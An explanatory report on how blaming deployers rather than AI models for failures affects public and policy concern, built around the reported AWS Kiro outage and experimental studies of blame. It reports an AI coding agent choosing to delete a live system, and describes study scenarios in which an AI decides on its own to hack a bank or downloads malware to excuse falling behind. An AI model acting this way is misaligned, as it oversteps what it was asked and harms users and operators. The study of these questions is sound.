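# How blaming deployers for AI failures affects public and policy concern about AI risk

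## What does it mean to attribute an AI failure to the deployer?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people can explain the failure by how the system behaves or by how its operators set it up, supervised it and used it. Blaming a careless operator could persuade the public that the AI itself is safe, but also that governments should control how organizations run AI. The issue has become pressing with the spread of AI agents, which take actions, such as running code, over many steps with little supervision.

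### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people familiar with the matter said a system used by customers went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. It had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

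Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a role (a set of permissions attached to an account) that someone had misconfigured. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also described the event as very small. It said that one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, had failed in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. GeekWire, a technology news site, summed up the defense as "user error, not AI error" and noted that Amazon sells these agents to its own customers, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome to the company.

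Some of the dispute is factual. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, and Amazon said the claim that this outage had affected AWS was entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment in the December outage.

If the newspaper's sources described the deletion correctly, though, both explanations can be true. In that case, the outage happened because the agent chose a deletion, its permissions allowed it, and no reviewer was there to stop it. All three were necessary. Amazon's point about other tools shows that the loose permission was dangerous whoever held it, but not that the agent's action was irrelevant to this outage. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error but didn't in this case.

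Analysts who start from a different question attribute a failure to a different cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, includes a similar case. An agent kept changing a cloud configuration in ways that recreated, or threatened to recreate, a store of user accounts, and the programmer complained that it had destroyed existing user data. The researchers classified the cause as a failure to follow instructions, which attributes the problem to the agent's behavior. An access specialist might have asked why nobody had protected the data against deletion.

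Two AI incident trackers give the Kiro outage labels that contradict Amazon's. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organization's incident monitor, describes the outage as a malfunction of the AI system that directly caused harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists "AI" as the main cause. Software generated both labels from news coverage, so they are not independent evidence of what went wrong, but they show how easily the same reports can support the opposite conclusion from Amazon's.

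When an event has several causes, people tend to single out whatever broke a norm, according to research on causal judgment reviewed in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). The Kiro story involves two broken norms. Engineers should not change a live system without a second approval, and an agent should not delete a live system to repair it. A speaker who mentions only one steers the audience toward that cause, so naming "the cause" is a choice about framing as well as a finding of fact.

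Records could still settle part of the dispute. By default, Kiro's agent must ask before it runs any command, but users can put commands on a trusted list that removes the prompt, according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*. That documentation dates from August 2026, so the settings may have been different in December 2025. A log showing that an engineer read the deletion command and approved it would strengthen Amazon's account. If the engineer had asked for a small repair and a broad trusted list had let a deletion through, the agent's choice would explain more of the outage. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

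### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is the organization that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is the organization or person that puts the system to use, sets its permissions and supervises it. The user is the person who gives the system a task, often an employee of the deployer. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, but it calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

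Deployer attribution means explaining an AI failure by what the people running the system did, such as choosing a wrong setting or failing to supervise. Amazon's phrase "user error" is a deployer attribution because the user worked for the deployer. Model attribution means explaining the failure by how the model itself behaves. Safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, but model attribution also covers failures of competence. The AI Incident Database, for example, filed the Kiro outage under lack of capability or robustness.

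Amazon both developed and deployed Kiro. In its explanation, it attributed the fault to itself as Kiro's operator and cleared itself as Kiro's seller. Other companies can also be involved. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes Kiro as running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers. A company that trained the underlying model may have had no say in the coding tool's design or the permissions at AWS.

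Default settings make it harder to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Kiro's guide *Autopilot* (May 2026) says that the agent works autonomously by default and applies changes to files immediately. Kiro's security documentation places "full responsibility on you" for configuring the list of trusted commands. A deployer who leaves a risky default in place has made a mistake, but the developer chose the default. So a failure can come from the developer's product design even when the model is not at fault.

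*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates causal attribution, which identifies the agent that produced an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies whoever authorized the agent's action. The Financial Times' sources addressed the causal question while Amazon addressed the question of authority, which is partly why neither fully addressed the other's account. The framework also allows for harm with no single decisive step. Many agents can each take a reasonable action and cause damage in combination, in which case it would be wrong to blame one setting or one model.

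Ordinary people can attribute the same failure to both the AI system and its deployer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, one participant gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting files, but reasoned that it could delete them only if the deployer's parameters allowed it.

### Employee, contractor or management

Blaming the deployer leaves open which people are at fault. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon cited "user (AWS employee) error", which points to an individual. Blaming an individual risks creating what scholars call a "moral crumple zone". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains this as the position of the nearest human operator, who absorbs blame for the failure of a wider system as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives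 the example of the Uber test car that killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018. The automated system failed to recognize the victim, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

Under the test in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the fairness of blaming an individual in such cases depends on whether they could practically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the engineer did not expect them either, the case for personal blame is weak.

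No contractor appears in the reports on Kiro, but *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a general pattern in which requiring human approval shifts liability onto users and contractors, while AI providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. A company that blames a contractor places the fault outside itself and can then present switching suppliers as the remedy.

Blame can also fall on management. According to TechRadar, the Financial Times' sources said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers at some of his clients were under pressure to deliver faster and gave the AI too much latitude, though he was not referring specifically to AWS. These details make the loose permission look less like one engineer's mistake and more like a result of company policy. Amazon itself partly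 shifted the blame from the user to the company in March 2026, when responding to reports of separate outages in its retail business. It again cited user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

A company can retrain an employee or replace a contractor without any change in the law, but a fault in management gives outsiders a reason to regulate the company. Blaming one employee may plausibly calm people when blaming management would not, though this is an inference from the remedies, not a measured effect.

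### The reassurance argument and the oversight argument

According to the reassurance argument, attributing failures to deployers lowers concern about models and makes the failures seem ordinary. A listener who hears "misconfigured access controls" accepts the explanation as complete and stops looking for another. The listener then has no reason to expect trouble from the same model elsewhere, because a wrong setting is confined to one company, while a fault in a model is present in every copy. This blocks spillover, the spread of a judgment from one AI system that failed to AI systems in general. Wrong settings are also an old and familiar problem. After enough failures with the same explanation, people come to see them as a normal part of learning a new technology, and pressure to do anything about models fades. Andersen came close to this attitude when he attributed part of the problem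 to collective learning, although he still expected firms to keep to their normal reviews and tests.

The reassurance argument depends on its first step, which assumes that blaming a person reduces the blame placed on the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. When the researchers added a developer to a story about harm involving AI, participants judged the human user less harshly, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. Blame seemed to shift between people without reducing the AI's share. This evidence is indirect, however, because adding a developer is not the same as revealing a deployer's mistake.

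According to the oversight argument, attributing failures to deployers raises support for rules on how AI is deployed. The listener reasons that if one loose permission lets an agent take down a service, every organization that gives agents similar access runs the same risk. People also can't rely on operators to be careful. TechTarget cites a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. (SonarSource sells a code-checking tool, so it has an interest in the finding.) Lawmakers already know how to govern careless conduct through required approvals, training, record-keeping and liability, so the listener concludes that deployers should face such rules.

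That conclusion can fail too, since a listener may decide that companies will fix the problem for their own sake. In Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab responded to the March retail outages by calling for senior review of AI-assisted changes to critical systems. He addressed business leaders, not legislators, and he also blamed the limits of the models. His article shows that a deployment failure can prompt calls for oversight, though in this case by the company itself rather than through law.

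### Four outcomes that "concern about AI" can mean

The two arguments appear to contradict each other mainly because "concern about AI" can mean four different things. A person may worry that models will behave dangerously, distrust the companies that run them, want rules on deployment (such as who can give an agent access to a live system), or want rules on model development (such as safety tests before release). One of these concerns can grow without the others. For example, someone who blames Amazon's management for the December outage could favor mandatory approvals for AI agents but see no need to test the models.

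| Outcome | Effect under the reassurance argument | Effect under the oversight argument |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about models | Falls | None required |
| Distrust of companies | Little change if blame stops at one employee | Rises if blame reaches management |
| Support for rules on deployment | None required in the basic form | Rises |
| Support for rules on model development | Falls | None required |

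Both arguments can therefore hold for the same incident, as attention shifts from how developers build models to how deployers run them. They conflict only under a stronger version of the reassurance argument, in which failures come to seem so ordinary that people lose interest in rules of every kind. Support for rules on deployment would then fall, whereas under the oversight argument it would rise. No known study has varied only the stated cause of a single AI incident and then measured support for policy, so evidence on these effects has to come from experiments and cases that test parts of the chain from blame to policy support.

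Amazon's response to the December outage fits either argument. The company introduced mandatory peer review, which requires a second person to approve access to live systems, and added staff training. A defender of the reassurance argument would expect this to settle the matter for the public since, on this view, people made a mistake, the company corrected its procedure, and Kiro needed no repair. A defender of the oversight argument would reply that Amazon had let an agent work on a live system without a second approval and required one only after an outage, so other companies may be running the same risk until a failure or a law makes them stop. The Decoder found it hard to reconcile the delay in adding these safeguards with a simple story of user error. But peer review would catch both a careless engineer and a badly behaved agent, so Amazon's choice of remedy doesn't show which caused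 the outage.

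## When a company blames the deployer, does the public agree?

The reassurance argument and the oversight argument both assume that people accept that the deployer was at fault. But people may not believe a company that blames the deployer. Public relations scholars have studied what companies say after a failure, and psychologists have asked people to divide the blame for hypothetical accidents, but almost no research combines the two.

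### What companies say

*"Rogue Machines" and Crisis Communication* (Prahl and Goh, 2021) examined how companies responded publicly to 23 AI failures. After such a failure, a company can say that its product acted on its own, which it could not say of ordinary equipment. It can also blame an employee, a customer or a supplier. The review did not examine how audiences reacted to these responses, and 23 cases are too few to show how often companies choose each explanation.

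*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines a much larger set of 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. In 2023 the database's editors began to tag reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledged an incident. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. The researchers found that only five of these reports met the editors' definition of an official response. The rest recorded how victims, parents or lawmakers reacted, or quoted statements that companies made only because a journalist or regulator asked. Companies in the database rarely volunteered an explanation, though they may have made statements that were never added to it.

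When companies did answer a question, they often blamed a third party or the user. After an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. This reply blames the deployer, since it shifts attention from how well the model predicts sepsis to how well the hospital adjusted it. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher instead pointed to an outside supplier, which it said had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

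A developer may not need to blame anyone if another company's name is on the product. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies in cases where other businesses had deployed their language models, but found several responses in cases where a large company had run a similar model itself. They suggest that the shift to third-party deployment may have made large developers less accountable. If so, some failures are attributed to deployers without any statement from the developer, because journalists question the business that customers dealt with.

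Richards and colleagues found the greatest public demand for legislation after incidents with no known developer or deployer, where there was no company to explain what happened. These incidents make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses, and about 80% of them involve deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, fake nude images of high school students circulated among their classmates in 2023. Parents organized, one of the students went to Washington with her mother to lobby for a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The researchers think people mobilized because the victims had no legal recourse. Lawmakers focused on punishing whoever made the images and paid little attention to the social media platforms that let people post deepfakes anonymously.

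So people can direct their anger at a human misuser without a company encouraging them to. But the data behind this finding are limited. The database depends on English-language news, which favors surprising and controversial stories, and a handful of editors submitted many of the reports. Richards and colleagues warn that it is not a representative sample of AI harms. The 29% share is also only about 14 incidents, and Westfield alone supplied 21 of the 163 tagged reports. The tag measures different things in different cases, since an anonymous deepfaker makes no statement and every recorded response has to come from someone else. Sexual images of schoolchildren would also probably have caused an outcry even if everyone had known who made them.

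### What crisis communication theory predicts

The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to predict how badly a crisis will damage an organization's reputation and which response will limit the damage (*Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis*, 2007). It builds on psychological research showing that people look for the causes of bad events and judge more harshly when someone could have controlled the cause.

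Coombs sorts crises into three clusters by how much responsibility the public places on the organization. People assign little responsibility for natural disasters, sabotage and false rumors, in which the organization is a victim. They assign somewhat more for accidents and product faults caused by technical error. They assign the most for crises they consider preventable, including deliberate misconduct as well as accidents and product faults caused by human error. People assign more responsibility if the organization has had similar crises before or already had a bad reputation.

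According to this theory, a company does more harm to its reputation by blaming its own staff than by blaming the technology. The company hired and trained its employees and decided how closely to supervise them, so saying that one of them made a mistake moves the event from the technical cluster to the preventable one. A company concerned only with its reputation as a competent operator should prefer to say that the technology malfunctioned.

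Amazon blamed human error rather than the technology for the Kiro outage, presumably because it also sells Kiro. People excuse an organization for a technical error because they assume it could not have foreseen the fault, but that excuse is weaker for a company that built the faulty technology. Incentives are simpler for companies that only develop or only deploy an AI system. A hospital would probably want to blame the software it bought, while the software's developer would want to blame the hospital.

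A developer that blames a customer is using what Coombs calls scapegoating, which he classes as a form of denial because the organization says someone outside it caused the crisis. If people believe it, this protects the developer much more than blaming an employee would, because the developer looks more like a victim of someone else's carelessness and people hold it responsible for very little. But it is also riskier. Coombs's guidelines recommend denial mainly for rumors and unfounded challenges, since an organization suffers more damage if it denies responsibility and then turns out to share it. A customer can also dispute the developer's story in a way that a junior employee usually can't, because it has its own logs and lawyers and a reputation to defend, and it may take its business elsewhere.

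AI agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. Coombs had equipment such as valves, brakes and aircraft parts in mind, and by technical error he meant that something broke. An agent that deletes a live system may be working as its engineers built it and still make a terrible choice. People could call that a technical error because no human chose the deletion, or a human error because a human gave the agent permission. The theory is also about the reputation of organizations, so it can predict that people will think less of Amazon, but not whether they will worry more about AI models.

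### The nearest human

Blame can fall on a person even if no company directs it there. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In her account, the operator who takes the blame also shields the technological system from it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse. But a light in the control room had led them to believe that a relief valve was closed when it had stuck open. A presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major factor in the accident's severity, but also criticized their training and the design of the control room. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors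 that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control of the aircraft.

Elish doesn't dispute that the operators in both cases made real mistakes, but she argues that their share of the blame exceeded their share of control. An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands all day could end up in a similar position, with formal authority over each command but little time to work out what it will do. If Elish is right, people should find it easiest to believe that the deployer is to blame when the accused is an individual who was close to the event. However, her evidence comes from case histories, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

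Richards and colleagues note that people typically blame the driver when a partly automated car crashes, but they found that reporters blamed Tesla for a group of crashes in which cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. One journalist pointed out that it was the third reported crash of this kind and asked why Tesla could sell a system it admitted was unfinished. Driver inattention is a good explanation for one such crash, but it becomes less convincing each time a different driver using the same software hits a parked emergency vehicle.

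A deployer can also try to shift blame onto the system. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterward. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. When Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

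In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a "remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its answers were accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The chatbot had indeed given the wrong answer, but the airline was still liable. The decision concerns legal liability and doesn't measure public opinion. But non-lawyers can easily follow the reasoning that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because it chose to put the chatbot in front of them.

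### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments can separate what these cases mix together, because researchers can change one party's behavior and keep the rest of the story roughly the same. The most detailed numbers on how people blame users, developers and AI come from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants in the UK and the US read about Henry Brown, a user of a popular AI system that hacked into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party heavily.

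In one version, Brown told the AI to hack the bank. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided on its own to hack. In a third, the AI also set its own goal. About 160 people were divided among the three versions in this stage, and blame in the third was almost identical to blame in the second. Another 160 people took part in a later study, which added the AI's developer to the first two versions. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked.

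| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little, user left the AI unsupervised | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The last version comes close to blaming the deployer. In it, the developer says that users should provide "continuous and attentive oversight", which might have caught the hacking in time. Brown had plainly not provided it. Even so, participants blamed him 14 points less than in the version without a developer, and they blamed the developer more than anyone else. They had also just learned that the developer had neglected its own tests, so a developer with a clean record might have persuaded more of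 them. The result suggests that blaming the user works badly once people know that the company was careless too.

The researchers have weak evidence for their conclusion that the developer's presence reduced blame only for the user. They compared groups recruited for different studies instead of randomly assigning people to hear about the developer or not, and the drop in the user's blame only just reached statistical significance. Blame for the AI was also about five points lower, which could be chance, and the gap between the user's ratings and the AI's did not differ significantly between the groups. Brown is also a private individual, and people might judge a company with a staff and a safety budget differently.

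Two other variations in the same paper matter for companies. In one, the researchers reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank. The human scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. People blamed a human more than an AI for the same act, which helps a company that can point to a human. The other variation split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, the split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, while the model scored 70 and the tool 79. Many AI products combine a model from one company with software from another. Explaining a product in this much technical detail may make the user look less responsible, even if the company wanted to blame the user.

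Research on automated cars gives more support to companies that blame people. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about cars that had killed a pedestrian. (The 2018 paper on autonomous vehicle accidents that reviewed research on broken norms is an earlier version of this work.) Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the second driver wrongly overrode a main driver who was doing the right thing. In others, the second driver failed to correct the main driver's mistake.

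When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This is the most helpful result in the literature for the reassurance argument, because it suggests that a human mistake can draw blame away from a machine that also failed. The researchers warned that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, and that it might be unwise to leave safety standards to juries.

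A human mistake reduces blame for a car but does not clearly reduce it for the AI that robbed a bank. One likely reason is the human's job. A person behind the wheel has an obvious duty to watch the road and step in, and everyone knows what stepping in would look like, whereas Brown had asked a vague question and could hardly have expected a bank robbery. If so, blaming the deployer should persuade people most when the human had a specific duty to stop the AI. Amazon's missing second approval fits that description better than a vague complaint about careless users would. However, the results on cars are inconsistent. The paper with the bank story cites two other studies, by Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved.

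A duty to prevent harm is also different from blame for harm. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments with 200 participants each, using real cases from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts have used in bail decisions. A human or an AI gave advice about bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants blamed the human and the AI to a similar degree for the same task, but they gave the human much more responsibility for carrying out the task and seeing that it went well. People may therefore agree with a company that its staff should have supervised the AI, and still blame the AI when something goes wrong.

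*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. The studies compared blame for AI systems that make important decisions about people, for their developers, and for their users, meaning whoever put the system to work. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. They blamed developers more when a decision seemed unfair, and users more when it seemed harmful. When the reason for a decision was openly discriminatory, such as one based on race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more, but not the AI.

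Whether people blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it makes sense to blame a machine, which no company controls in the short run. Participants who thought it made sense blamed the AI as much as they blamed the humans, while those who thought it didn't make sense did not blame the AI. A statement that blames the deployer will therefore sound obvious to people who already think machines can't be at fault, but it will have more trouble persuading everyone else. Lima and colleagues also raise a worry opposite to Elish's, that AI systems could absorb blame that humans deserve. Their finding that developers and users still attract heavy blame suggests that AI would shield them only partly.

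Companies also choose how to describe the AI. Amazon compared Kiro to any other developer tool, and people might hold a "tool" less responsible than an "agent" that "decides" things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of wording on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants read short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong information about allergens and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. They ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. Then they read several pages of articles about AI and ranked the three parties again in new scenarios.

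Some participants read articles that described AI as thinking and acting on its own. Others read the same articles reworded to describe people using AI to do things. The wording made little or no difference to any of the three rankings when the researchers analyzed the articles on language models and recommendation systems together. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive for the rankings of users and of the AI.

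A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI and came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favored little or no change in how they ranked the responsibility of users and of developers or deployers. Hou and colleagues did not design the study to compare developers with deployers, and they combined the two into a single option, so the results don't show which one participants had in mind. The ranking also didn't allow ties, which hides the common reaction of blaming everyone. And general articles about AI are a weaker test than a company's defense of its own conduct the day after an accident.

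### How far a company's explanation can stick

None of these experiments showed people a real company's statement and measured whether they believed it, so any forecast has to combine results from different settings. Together, the results suggest that the public is most likely to agree with the company when one identifiable person had a clear duty to stop the AI and demonstrably failed, and nothing suggests that the company was negligent. The research on cars gives some reason to think that people would then blame the machine less, too. People are less likely to agree with the company if it skipped tests, if the same product has failed for other people, or if the AI chose a harmful method after an innocent request.

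The AWS outage has features from both lists. People readily blame humans for lapses like the missing approval. But if Kiro itself chose the deletion, the outage also resembles the version in which participants gave the AI 74 points and the user 50. The most plausible public reaction is to accept that Amazon's staff made a mistake and keep blaming the AI too.

A company might still be blamed even if the public fully accepts its explanation. People who believe an employee caused an accident can still hold the employer responsible, as Coombs's theory predicts. A developer can shift more of the blame by persuading the public that a customer was at fault, but only if the customer's mistake was serious and the developer's own record is clean. Otherwise, people are more likely to blame both than to blame the customer alone. This is a problem for the reassurance argument, since in most of these experiments,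 people were willing to blame the humans and the machine together.

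## Does blaming a person protect the reputation of AI?

In experiments on blame, participants judge who was at fault for one accident. The reassurance argument also assumes that blaming a human protects trust in other AI systems. But someone could blame only the engineer for a deleted system and still become nervous about every AI agent that engineers supervise. Researchers have come closest to testing this assumption by comparing an AI that fails with a human who fails in the same way.

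### How one failure changes expectations of other AI systems

*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports the largest set of experiments, with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants. In one study, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to miscalculate benefits. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

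People generalize an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize a person's failure to other people, which Longoni and colleagues call "algorithmic transference." Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The Arkansas story produced a d of 0.36. Similar stories produced 0.35 in a sample that matched the US population and 0.34 among people who worked or had trained in technology. Across the main studies, the effect ranged from about 0.3 to 0.65. Participants who read about an algorithm's failure were also less inclined to apply for benefits from an agency that used an algorithm.

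They attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. In a study, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing it at 4.46, a large difference (d = 0.96). Statistically, this belief accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect.

If that explanation is right, people should generalize less when they think AI systems differ from each other. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that states hired different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the expected failure rating for the next algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person. A company that blames one wrong setting makes a similar claim, because settings vary between customers. But the claim only helps if people think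 the setting failed rather than the model. Telling people that AI systems have little in common is also harder when many products, including Kiro, run on models from the same few developers.

Human oversight also removed the effect. Participants in another study read that an algorithm in Michigan had got most of its disability benefit calculations wrong, and then judged a new algorithm in Ohio. They rated the chance of errors at 5.39 if the Ohio algorithm decided alone, and 4.30 if it assisted a person who made the final decision. They may simply have expected the person to catch mistakes. Only the new algorithm was described as having oversight, and participants weren't told whether anyone had supervised the failed one. A company that blames an inattentive engineer is in a worse position, because it reveals that a person was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't.

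The effect was stronger among people uncomfortable with new technology, and was not statistically significant among those relatively comfortable with it.

One result from Longoni and colleagues seems to count against the reassurance argument, but it is weak evidence about deployer attribution. They asked participants whether causes inside or outside the algorithm or person explained its behavior, and the answers did not account for the difference in generalization. This might suggest that pointing to an outside cause, such as a bad setting, does little to protect the reputation of other AI systems. However, the questions were about why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, not why the calculations were wrong. A participant could think that an algorithm runs because an agency switched it on and still blame its errors on its design.

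The studies also lacked a comparison group that read about no failure, so they show that people expected worse of the next algorithm than of the next person, but not how much reading about a failure had changed either expectation. Some of the studies tried to even out prior expectations by telling everyone that 35 to 40% of such benefit calculations are inaccurate.

### Judging all AIs by the actions of one

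*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison group. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant on a busy workday. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' jobs. In the other, it followed standard procedure and downloaded ordinary software.

In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about an unnamed assistant and then about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, 684 participants answered questions about an assistant named Ezal and about all AIs and all humans. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to do various wrong things, on a scale from 1 to 7.

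| Group | After an ordinary act | After an immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, and the damage was not significantly greater for chatbots than for humans. In the second, an AI's misconduct still damaged the reputation of all AIs, but a human's misconduct made no real difference to how people saw humanity. Like Longoni and colleagues, Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. But the two experiments differed in several ways, so the results don't show whether the name, the broader group or the request to rate both AIs and humans caused the change.

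The "double standard" in the title refers to how much opinions changed. Participants started with a better opinion of AIs than of humans, which left more room for it to fall. Even after reading about a malicious AI, they still thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans in general.

One bad human assistant made people think worse of human assistants, though not of humanity as a whole. Blaming a careless engineer could similarly backfire on a company by making people warier of the engineers who run AI agents at other companies, which would support the argument for oversight. This is a guess from one experiment about deliberate sabotage, and people may be more forgiving of an honest mistake.

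People may also generalize from systems they have used themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who worked with several algorithms and saw one perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### Why a brand can benefit when AI takes the blame

The results are quite different when researchers ask about the company. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found across eight studies that people were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when an employee did. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about a fictional investment company. When an error had cost customers money, participants rated the company 4.55 out of 7 if a computer program had made the error and 3.63 if a financial manager had. When the story involved no error, ratings did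 not differ significantly between a company that relied on algorithms and one that relied on people.

The difference also affected what people did. In one study, an electronics retailer had run a charity advertisement that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". Participants could donate to the World Health Organization through the retailer, out of the $1.50 they earned for taking part. They gave an average of about 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In another study, people offered more free career advice to an online platform after an algorithm's mistake than after an employee's.

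This fits Coombs's view that human error damages an organization more than technical error. Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that people believe an algorithm has less mental capacity than a person to plan, judge right from wrong or control itself, so they hold it less responsible for harm and are less angry at the brand.

People may therefore be less angry at a company when an algorithm makes a mistake than when an employee does, yet be more likely to expect the same mistake elsewhere. They have little reason to be angry at an algorithm that can't tell right from wrong, and this helps the company that used it. But if they also think that algorithms are much the same, they will expect the next one to make the same mistake. They may see no reason to expect it from a different employee elsewhere.

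This creates a conflict for a company like Amazon that both runs and sells AI agents. Blaming Kiro could have made people more forgiving of AWS, but also more suspicious of Kiro and its competitors.

Longoni and colleagues tested part of this idea in a further study with 299 participants. People thought another algorithm was more likely to repeat a benefits failure (5.14 out of 7) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). When the story named only a brand, they mostly assumed that humans had made the decisions. So a company that describes a failure as its own, without mentioning AI, may spare other users of AI some suspicion. But no experiment in either paper measured the reputations of both the failed company and AI in general after the same incident, so the conflict is an inference from separate studies.

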